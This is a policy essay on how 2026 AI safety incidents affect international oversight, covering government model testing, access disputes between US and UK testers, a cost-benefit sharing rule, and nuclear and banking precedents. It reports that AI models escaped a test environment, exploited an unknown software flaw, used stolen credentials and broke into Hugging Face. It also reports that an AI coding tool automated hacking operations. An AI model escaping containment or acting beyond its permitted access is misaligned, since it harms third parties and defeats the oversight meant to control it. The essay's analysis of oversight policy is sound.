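# How high-profile safety incidents affect international AI oversight

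## Safety incidents, model testing and the two ways governments can respond

When an advanced AI system breaks into a company's network, or its safeguards publicly fail in some other way, governments have broadly two options. They can test the next models together, exchange reports of what went wrong and agree on common methods, or they can keep the models, tests and findings within their own borders. The choice also matters to countries other than the one where a model is built, because a few companies build the strongest models and a failure can cause damage anywhere.

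Governments responded in both ways in one week of September 2026. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21, asking for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. The American and British governments did not sign. Three days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep new models from British government testers until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the Politico report the next day.

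Both moves followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing, as described in Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The 22 leaders cited such break-ins as a reason for their appeal. The incidents are less clearly linked to the White House request. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request came amid official worry about the hacking risks of stronger models. But a senior official told Politico that American review first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is right, the incidents strengthened an existing preference.

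### What counts as an incident, and as a test

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, acts outside its permitted limits, or turns out to have failing safeguards. For example, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own) has caused an incident if it leaves its test environment and reads files on a stranger's server, even if it damages nothing.

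Dangerous capabilities are a borderline case of a safety incident. A developer might discover in its own laboratory that a model can find serious weaknesses in widely used software. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but a government may still want to know at once. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, would require developers of the most advanced models to report such capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. The same deadline would apply to security breaches and safety incidents. For the gravest incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress.

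A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term was originally narrower. In Lawfare, some of the people who introduced it in a July 2023 white paper restated their definition as a model at the frontier of capability that could also have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. That second condition is awkward for testing policy, because tests are supposed to find out whether a model has such abilities. The broader definition avoids this problem. It also makes clear that the frontier moves with every major release, so a tester who had access to last spring's best model has to get access again for this autumn's.

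Pre-release testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the public can use it. A foreign government can often buy access after release like any other customer, but early access lets it find problems while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch, and often gives it a less restricted version to test. Timing matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

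### What a government tester needs

Testers need the version of the model that the developer plans to release. Developers keep adjusting a model until launch, and a test result applies only to the version and settings tested. For example, a model given an hour to work on a problem can succeed where the same model fails when given only a minute.

Testers also need time, because dangerous abilities do not always show on the first attempt. In a process called capability elicitation, they try different instructions and tools over many rounds to get the best performance a model can give. If they stop too early, they can mistake a badly posed task for a missing ability. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* describes a US executive order that "more or less" demands government access for 30 days before a public release.

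Safeguards also make testing harder. A model on public sale refuses many harmful requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what a criminal could extract by bypassing the safeguards. Developers therefore frequently give the US testing center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These versions are more dangerous than the public product, so handing them over requires confidence in the tester's security. A company or government may have less confidence in a foreign institute's security.

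Some tests also need secret information, because testers can't judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct unless they know the correct answer. The American agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings in specialists from other parts of government. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Even a close ally needs separate permission to join this work.

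A government can use each of these needs to limit a foreign tester without refusing outright. Officials can let a model go abroad only with its safeguards intact, keep the classified part of the work to themselves, or send the model late. If the home government takes the full 30 days and the developer launches the model on day 31, a foreign institute that has to wait its turn gets no time to test it before release.

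Governments have mostly relied on developers' consent for access to their models. Stan notes that leading laboratories let Britain's institute test their models voluntarily, and the US center also works through voluntary agreements. Governments wanted to see the models before any legislature had passed a law about them, and developers got expert findings on weapons and hacking that their own staff, who lacked security clearances, could not easily produce. Developers may also have hoped that cooperating would make a law seem less urgent.

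Observers disagree about how voluntary the American arrangement still is. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached companies. Analysts at the Center for American Progress call it voluntary "in name only", because in June the administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The White House had not released the framework's terms when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not use them to settle the dispute.

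Some of the pressure for a firmer legal basis comes from the industry. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national requirements tied to a model's capabilities. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton also wants compulsory vetting, but objects that the US center's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. A legal duty to submit models would help little if the testers could not keep up. An American duty would not necessarily help testers abroad either, although consent is an especially weak basis for their access. Britain gained early access to American models without a treaty, so Washington was able to ask for that access to stop without passing a new law.

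### Who does the testing

Today's testing bodies grew out of two summits. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, the summit's declaration treated AI safety as a scientific field concerned with evaluating, preventing and mitigating the risks of advanced systems. Governments could act on that framing by building technical institutes, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 they agreed to link those institutes together.

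The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Despite its funding, AISI depends on developers for access to their models, and in practice on the government of the country where those developers are based.

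Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a unit of the Commerce Department within NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025. The latest name fits a wider federal shift from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) discusses. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

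The US office that would cooperate with foreign testers is also supposed to protect American firms from foreign rules. The tasks of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to secure US dominance of international standards.

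CAISSI has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would transfer there. By November, the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A foreign institute that wants early access may therefore be dealing with technical staff who don't make the decisions.

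The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand information from developers and evaluate models itself, so its access does not depend only on developers' consent. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents to the office.

The institutes meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024), issued under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, traces its origin to the Seoul summit. The members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, and NIST announced that the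 US institute would be its first chair. The network can draft methods and compare results, but it cannot compel anyone to provide a model.

The network took its present name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American center and the network had now all dropped the word "safety" from their names within 2025. Names are weak evidence of policy, but governments that disagree about which risks need rules may find it easier to agree on how to measure a model.

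### Five signs that separate shared from national oversight

The effect of a safety incident on international oversight is easier to judge from five things that leave some record: who tests models, whether foreign testers get access to them, whether test results are shared, whether incident reports are shared across borders, and whether countries use the same standards. "Cooperation" is too vague a measure, because ministers can sign an appeal for openness in the same month that officials close a testing program.

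| Sign | Shared evaluation | National control |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Institutes from several countries, together or side by side | The developer's home government alone |
| Foreign access | Foreign testers get a usable version before release | Foreign testers wait for the home review or the public launch |
| Results | Institutes exchange findings, or accept one another's | Findings stay with the home agency and the developer |
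| Incident reports | Other governments receive them | Reports stop at the home government |
| Standards | Institutes use common methods | Each government uses its own |

In shared evaluation, governments can run tests together, use common methods, or accept one another's results. The most demanding version is mutual recognition, under which one authority accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them. A common tool of national control is national-first review, a rule or request that the developer's home government test a model before any foreign government sees it. This need not end foreign testing. If the home agency finishes early and passes the model on, the foreign institute loses little more than some days. The date the institute receives the model and the state of the safeguards are more informative than whether it gets access.

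Results are harder to observe from outside because even institutes that favor openness withhold some information. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a Canadian argument for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would publish their purpose and methods but withhold test material on weapons or hacking and details of how to bypass a model's safeguards. An institute may have shared an unpublished result confidentially with an ally or not shared it at all.

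Common standards are easier to see, but their importance is easy to overstate. Network members published agreed practices in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Around their 2026 meeting in Seoul, they also completed a first guidance document on how to choose test tasks and make results comparable. The guidance helps institutes understand each other's findings, but it doesn't help an institute that has no model to test.

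In the weeks after the summer's incidents, the signs moved independently of one another. Domestic testing grew with the new American framework. Foreign access shrank when the White House made its request about British testers, then recovered, if the Telegraph's account of a reversal in October is right. On October 9, according to The Straits Times, a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents. That should improve what Washington knows, but a domestic reporting duty does not by itself get the reports to London or Singapore, and the 22 leaders had asked for that kind of sharing. Work on common methods continued, with both Britain and the United States still in the network. The incidents did little to bring this about, as the members had been working on the questions since at least February.

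Access can also change much faster than standards. The network finished its first guidance document about 20 months after its launch. The press first reported that Britain was losing early access to American models, then reported 17 days later that Britain could have that access back.

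## How an incident changes a government's reasons to share or withhold

A government can open or close foreign access to a model within days because the decision depends largely on what officials believe about the model, and one incident can change those beliefs. Since at least the 1980s, political scientists have studied how sudden events change policy. Their work predates frontier AI, but it helps explain why the same break-in could strengthen the case for shared testing in some countries and for national control in the United States.

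### Why a crisis favors plans that already exist

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The political stream includes the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, a short period in which people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can join the three streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace the idea to a 1972 "garbage can" model of organizations, in which people work under time pressure, have unclear preferences, and drift in and out of decisions.

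An incident can create an opportunity for new policy, but officials' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable plan from nothing. The plan they adopt is therefore often older than the incident, and its backers only have to present it as the answer. Kingdon wrote that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", a line that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes as practical advice.

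On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the next day. The bill would require large developers to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors had presumably been working on it before the disclosure. Klonick argues that a kill switch was the wrong remedy for a company that had disabled its own safeguards, but the better remedies she lists include incident reporting, which the bill would also require.

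Supporters of national control also had plans ready. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came before the July break-in, and so did American-first review, if the official who spoke to Politico was right. Supporters of shared testing had less to offer at short notice. Their network could not obtain models for its members, and the 22 leaders were still asking for shared incident reports in September. A sudden chance to change policy favors the side with working tools, which in 2026 was the side that wanted national control.

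*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes "focusing events" as sudden, rare and harmful events that can expose a policy failure and mobilize people to correct it, but adds that they work differently at different times and in different fields. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of them changed policy.

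AI incidents have been just as uneven in their effects. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several that Washington largely ignored. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, which also drew little reaction. The Hugging Face break-in appears to have done much less damage, yet on August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its data.

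According to the essay, the source of the news mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves stressed the importance of the summer's break-ins, whereas little-known security firms published the details of the Mexican case. That is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways. The OpenAI model also found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which the essay calls a uniquely serious ability. Officials who had ignored the first few incidents may also have found it harder to ignore another. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

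Kingdon's framework is a limited guide here. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, but they cite a 2016 review that found researchers use the same terms but define them differently. Kingdon built the framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, and scholars have only recently applied it to international organizations. It helps explain why an old plan suddenly succeeds, but is less useful for predicting which one will succeed.

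### How experts shape what a government wants

After a shock, a government may not know which policy serves its interests. Peter Haas, who studied international cooperation, thought this uncertainty gave experts unusual influence. His *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject (Haas 1992) defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a practical policy aim.

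Haas argued that leaders often turn to a network of experts only after a crisis breaks institutional habits. In the confusion, leaders can't easily identify their allies or tell which strategy will keep them in power, and normal procedures may stop working. Experts can change a government's view of its own interests by explaining what caused the problem and who stands to lose from it. If experts in several countries hold the same view, their governments may adopt compatible policies without one forcing the others.

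Haas also described the view of some political scientists that leaders accept technical advice only when it serves goals they already have. Leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, and blame them if it goes wrong. Haas accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. In a case study from the same journal issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, expert agreement was possible only on matters far from the political dispute.

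AI testers only partly fit Haas's definition of an expert community. The institutes in the international network have begun to agree on what makes a test valid, but they do not clearly share a policy aim, since the American center must also guard US firms against foreign rules. When the danger is hacking or weapons, American officials can turn to specialists in their own security agencies, who may see little use in a foreign tester. Haas allowed for expert communities that work mainly within one country, citing the American and Soviet specialists on nuclear arms control. A crisis that sends leaders to experts will therefore promote sharing only if those experts think a foreign tester would help.

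Research offers little guidance on how often that happens. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later work focused narrowly on groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. Security officials have been studied less, though their advice may matter most for access to AI models.

### Fault-revealing and capability-revealing incidents

Experts and officials also have to decide how to interpret an incident. Kingdon's followers use "ambiguity" to describe a situation that people can think about in more than one way, and the Hugging Face break-in fits this description. Klonick describes three camps. Enthusiasts, including Hugging Face's chief executive, marveled that the models had managed the break-in autonomously. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction agreed that the models were powerful and took this as a reason to stop.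 Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Many security specialists instead blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

The first two camps belong together on the question of foreign access, because both took the break-in as evidence of what the models could do. A capability-revealing incident mainly shows that a system can do something of military or criminal value, while a fault-revealing incident mainly shows that a system is unreliable or poorly controlled. Chernobyl was almost purely fault-revealing, since foreign governments learned nothing from it that they could use as a weapon. Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, was capability-revealing, and the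 United States reacted by building up its own capabilities. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts how Congress responded within a year with billions of dollars for education, and how the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959.

The Hugging Face break-in gives governments a reason to support outside checks on AI developers and a reason to restrict access to their models. OpenAI's containment failed, and Hugging Face publicly described the attack five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Those facts suggest that someone other than the developer should check its controls. But the models had also found an unknown weakness in another company's software, used stolen credentials and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. An official who focuses on those capabilities may want fewer people to have access to the model,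 whatever their nationality.

American officials drew both conclusions. The state attorneys general treated the event as a fault, complaining that OpenAI had acted without "reasonable controls or oversight". The White House made its request about British testers amid worry about the hacking abilities of stronger models, treating those abilities as something to guard.

Developers can influence which reading prevails. Klonick argues that OpenAI portrayed its models as so capable that they fought their way out, which made its apology double as an advertisement shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. She worries that Congress will choose the wrong rules. The same framing could also lead foreign testers to lose access, because a company that stresses its model's power gives its government a reason to keep the model at home. The capability reading is still more than publicity, because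 a poorly built test environment explains how the models got out but not how they found a previously unknown flaw.

### The debate over AI "warning shots"

Writers on AI policy use "warning shot" for an event that makes a much worse future danger believable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, treated whether such an event would help as an open question. It proposed historical case studies to find out what turns a warning into effective change, and asked what reporting systems would let critical information circulate afterwards. By the summer of 2026, people on both sides of the question had real events to argue about.

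Optimists think small incidents may be enough to make governments act. *Warning Shots*, a post on the blog The Real AI, says the main obstacle is that people aren't paying attention, and that both incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and public statements by experts can change this. The post also rejects the usual comparison with earlier disasters. It says politicians could mostly wait for those to happen before acting because their own lives were not at risk, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understand this should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. The post instead compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

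That precedent is discouraging for shared oversight. The post notes that after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details. Both went on to build large arsenals. Leaders can take a technology very seriously and conclude that they need more of it than their rivals have. One reader of the post raised a different objection, that most people's beliefs respond more to vivid experience than to logic, and suggested that realistic fictional scenarios could substitute for a disaster.

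*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the news from Washington surprisingly good but said it might be too soon to credit the hack for it. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives a reason to expect more chances to learn. AI systems are very strong at some tasks and weak at others, so a system may overestimate its abilities and fail visibly before it can do something catastrophic.

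Sceptics doubt that people will draw the right lesson from an incident. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for a warning shot to succeed. The event has to be likely, come early enough to matter, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. People also have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development because of it, which the essay calls "backlash". Finally, a legitimate policy response has to be ready, as Kingdon also argued. The essay predicts that many incidents will not produce backlash. If AI helps someone attack a power grid, the victims may buy AI defenses. If AI-written software makes drones far deadlier, generals may ask for more of it, and any backlash may come only from governments that have fallen behind.

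The essay's goal is to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than humans, which requires more than shared testing. An incident that fails the essay's test could still persuade two governments to test models together. But the essay's reasoning about backlash also applies to access. A government that sees a military advantage in a model has a reason to withhold it, and the most alarmed governments may have no such model to share.

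*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a clear disaster would probably come from a system much weaker than the ones its authors fear most, so the response might not address those stronger systems at all. A comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who considers a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because another person can call the same event an easily patched bug. The summer of 2026 supports part of each view. Congress reacted within a day to an incident with no reported deaths, a response many people had thought impossible without a catastrophe. But the hopeful argument is mostly about whether governments will act, and a government can act quickly and decisively by withholding information.

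### An illustrative rule for sharing a model

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of incident pull in opposite directions. It is an illustration, and the numbers are in arbitrary units. Suppose that the host state, the country where the developer is based, shares a model with a foreign tester if

**p × L × r > q × C**

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L is the loss the flaw would cause, and r is the share of flaws that only the second tester would catch. The left side is the loss the host can expect to avoid by sharing, assuming the developer fixes what the tester finds. On the right, q is the chance that access leaks dangerous abilities, and C is the damage from a leak.

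| Situation | Benefit of sharing (p × L × r) | Cost of sharing (q × C) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 0.10 × 1000 × 0.2 = 20 | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | Share |
| Fault-revealing incident | 0.20 × 1000 × 0.2 = 40 | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | Share |
| Capability-revealing incident | 0.10 × 1000 × 0.2 = 20 | 0.02 × 5000 = 100 | Withhold |
| Both at once | 0.20 × 1000 × 0.2 = 40 | 0.02 × 5000 = 100 | Withhold |
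| Both at once, with secure access | 0.20 × 1000 × 0.2 = 40 | 0.005 × 5000 = 25 | Share |

In this example, an incident that reveals a fault doubles p, the chance officials assign to a serious flaw, which strengthens the case for a second tester. An incident that reveals a capability raises C, the harm from a leak, from 500 to 5,000, because a leak would now give away something much more dangerous. When an incident does both, the host withholds access unless it can reduce q, the chance of a leak, to below 0.008. Secure access that cuts q to 0.005 is enough.

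The same secure access would not be enough after an incident that revealed only a capability, because the cost of 25 would still exceed the benefit of 20. Security measures can also make the foreign tester less useful, for instance by restricting some tools or settings. In the last row of the table, sharing is no longer worthwhile if r drops below 0.125. A host that responds to a fault by improving its own testing may also leave less for anyone else to find. If r halves while p doubles, the benefit returns to 20.

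The result depends heavily on the assumption that an incident that reveals a model's capabilities leaves L unchanged. But a flaw in a more powerful model could do more harm. If L rose tenfold along with C, the benefit of sharing would be 200 and the downside 100, so the host would share. Supporters of foreign testing can therefore accept that a model is dangerous and still argue for a second tester, if they can show that its flaws threaten the host country.

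The rule leaves out much of what governments care about. It is applied to each model separately, although refusing an ally access to one may damage cooperation on other matters. It also omits commercial rivalry, such as a developer's fear that its methods will reach a foreign competitor, and domestic politics, where officials may lose support if they appear to give away a national advantage. Officials may also withhold access to avoid blame. If a model leaks from a foreign institute, critics can point to the official who approved the access, but if a flaw goes undetected, it is hard to prove that a second tester would have caught it. Officials who worry about their careers may therefore give a leak more weight than its expected damage justifies.

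If the host withholds its findings, the foreign state can withhold its own in return or make testing a condition of selling the model in its market. The host should add any such penalty to the benefit of sharing. After the capability-revealing incident in the table, the penalty would have to exceed 80 units to change the host's decision. A country with a large market might be able to impose a penalty of that size, but a small country probably could not.

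## Accidents that led to shared international rules

Governments have the strongest reason to share information after an accident that exposes a fault and harms people in countries that had no warning. Nuclear power, banking and public health have each had such an accident, and governments then accepted rules they had earlier put off. They mostly agreed to warn one another and use common methods, and rarely allowed foreign inspections.

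### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply the station with electricity during a blackout. They withdrew most of the control rods and switched off some safety systems, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The power surged, explosions tore the reactor open, and its burning core sent radioactive gas and dust across much of Europe.

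The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors. Sweden found out at about 10 a.m. on April 28, when radiation alarms sounded at the gate of its Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometers from Chernobyl. Forsmark seemed the likely source, so managers evacuated everyone they could spare. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) recounts how a defense laboratory then traced the source with air samplers it kept for verifying nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident, and wind data to the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

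Later that day the Soviet news agency Tass announced that an accident had damaged a reactor. According to UPI (1986), the Soviet government had never acknowledged a nuclear accident before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which deals with peaceful nuclear power within the United Nations system, received no official word until two days after the explosion.

The delay made it harder to keep contamination out of milk. Much of it gets there when cows eat fresh grass, so a government that knows a radioactive cloud is coming can keep them off pasture. Sweden could set its grazing limits only after the cloud had arrived. But a prompt warning would not have prevented all the harm. In the worst-hit areas, many slaughtered reindeer carried more than 30 times the permitted level of radioactive cesium, and reindeer were the main livelihood of the Sami people who herded them.

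Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had discussed mutual help after nuclear accidents since 1958, but by 1967 they had given up on a draft treaty. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, revived the idea. From 1981 to 1984, the United States tried and failed to persuade other governments to negotiate a binding agreement on emergency response. According to the US audit agency GAO, many of them thought a treaty would intrude on their own regulation. They settled for voluntary guidelines.

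The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) already advised neighboring countries to agree to alert each other to any dangerous release that might cross a border. The Soviet Union was one of 19 countries represented at the drafting meetings, though an IAEA official told GAO that the Soviets had not taken an active part.

After the Chernobyl explosion, governments turned the existing guidelines into two treaties within months. Government experts began work on July 21, 1986, and finished both drafts in about a month. IAEA members adopted them on September 26, exactly five months after the explosion. Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest that they acted quickly because the crisis created an opportunity to adopt a plan that already existed.

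The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a country to tell the IAEA and any state that may be physically affected "forthwith" what happened, when and where. The country must then supply what it knows about the cause, the composition and height of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Every party to the convention must also keep a contact point on call at all times.

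The duty applies only if a release could be "of radiological safety significance for another State", a phrase the treaty does not define. The country that had the accident makes the first judgment. In a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the German lawyer Norbert Pelzer concludes that the treaty creates "obligations for the willing only". After Chernobyl, he writes, the Soviet Union maintained that the release had no harmful effects abroad. Had the treaty been in force, the Soviet government would probably have stayed silent and would have been within its rights.

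France and Italy raised the same worry at the time. The US State Department defended the vague wording, telling GAO that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data. That is a fair objection to a numerical threshold, but the 1985 guidelines included a trigger that needed no such calculation. A neighboring state should be told at once if a plant's emergency plan required it to alert the local authorities and its emergency planning zone crossed the border. Sweden was much too far away for that rule to help, but the drafters could have kept the alert to local authorities as the trigger and dropped the condition about distance. That would have made it harder for an evasive government to avoid notifying other countries.

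The treaty has other gaps. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognized nuclear powers promised to do so. A country can also opt out of the treaty's procedures for settling disputes.

The companion treaty on assistance requires even less. A country may request help, and the country it asks must promptly decide whether to give any. An earlier draft would have required states to use their "best endeavours" to help, but negotiators dropped the phrase. The treaty did set up a channel for requests, which had been missing when, about four days after the explosion, Soviet citizens working at the IAEA unofficially approached American colleagues about buying plastic film to hold down radioactive dust.

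Neither treaty required the Soviet Union to pay for the damage. Two older agreements on liability existed, but in January 1989 they did not cover 272 of the world's 414 nuclear power plants, including all 56 in the Soviet Union.

Pelzer still thinks the treaties helped, because they replaced vague custom with a written duty and encouraged neighboring countries to add stricter agreements. Finland and the Soviet Union concluded one in January 1987. The latest count, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, is 136 parties, including several international organizations.

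### Peer review instead of inspection

To prevent accidents rather than only warn of them, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed compulsory safety standards in 1986, with international inspections to enforce them. No IAEA team had examined the Chernobyl reactor. The agency had offered safety visits since 1982, but only to governments that invited them, and each government kept the findings for its own use. None of the 16 visits up to April 1987 was to a Soviet plant.

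The United States had campaigned for a treaty on emergencies but opposed compulsory standards. American officials argued that countries would agree only on the weakest standards, and many other governments thought a compulsory system would be costly and intrude on national sovereignty. The IAEA's existing standards were voluntary, and in a 1983 survey by the agency, only nine countries reported that they had officially endorsed them or used them as a legal requirement.

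The industry moved sooner than governments did. In May 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They had a strong motive to join, because another disaster like Chernobyl, in any country, could turn voters worldwide against nuclear power. They modeled WANO on a body that US power companies had set up after Three Mile Island. Members exchange reports of mishaps and send experienced staff to examine one another's plants. The reports stay confidential, which makes operators more candid but prevents the public and foreign governments from checking whether a plant has acted on reviewers' advice.

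Governments took until 1994 to agree on a nuclear safety treaty. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, who was secretary to the group of experts that drafted it, describes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume how governments split into two camps. Countries with few or no nuclear plants, most of them European, wanted a detailed treaty covering the whole industry, and some wanted compulsory checks by the IAEA. Countries with large nuclear programs wanted broad principles and no outside controls. The second group mostly won. It had more bargaining power because a safety treaty without those countries would achieve little. The final text could not take effect until 17 states with reactors had ratified it.

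The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. It requires each member to have an independent regulator, a licensing system and emergency plans. It also calls for all "reasonably practicable" improvements to older plants and, if those are not enough, plans to shut them down as soon as practically possible. But a government may consider its energy needs and the economic impact when it sets the shutdown date.

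The treaty relies on peer review instead of inspection. Each government reports on its own compliance at least every three years, and the others read the report, ask questions and discuss it in confidence. Members that disagree about what the treaty means must consult each other, but the treaty provides no other way to settle the disagreement. The drafters called the treaty an "incentive convention", expecting a government's self-interest and the opinion of its peers to work better than outside control.

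Supporters can point out that by 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined the treaty, and many had begun to publish their reports. At that year's meeting, the members concluded that every country present was complying. This is weak evidence of safety, because governments reviewed one another in private. Japan was already a member, and the disaster at its Fukushima plant happened six years later.

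The governments that split over the 22 leaders' appeal on AI in September 2026 resemble the two camps of the early 1990s, since most of the countries that signed have no frontier AI developers. The nuclear precedent suggests that the countries that do have them would accept a duty to explain themselves long before they accepted foreign inspectors.

### Herstatt Bank and the Basel Committee

Bank supervisors went further than nuclear regulators in dividing up oversight, and they did it without a treaty. On June 26, 1974, West German officials closed Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne that had lost far more than its capital on currency trades. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Several foreign banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks that day and never received the dollars they were owed in return.

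The failure showed that a national regulator could close a bank correctly under its own law and still cause losses abroad. Supervisors in the European Community had met informally since 1972, and the central bank governors of the leading Western economies already met regularly in Basel, Switzerland. By the end of 1974 the governors had created a standing group of supervisors, now called the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

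In September 1975 the committee agreed on a short set of principles known as the Concordat. Under these principles, no foreign branch or subsidiary of a bank should escape supervision, and the home and host authorities should share the task. The Concordat also encouraged host countries to let a bank's home supervisor inspect the bank's offices on their territory, or to inspect them on the home supervisor's behalf.

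None of this was legally binding. The committee still has no power over any bank or government, and its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them. Members complied largely because they needed each other's cooperation. For example, British supervisors wanted information about the German banks operating in London, and German supervisors wanted information about those banks' London offices.

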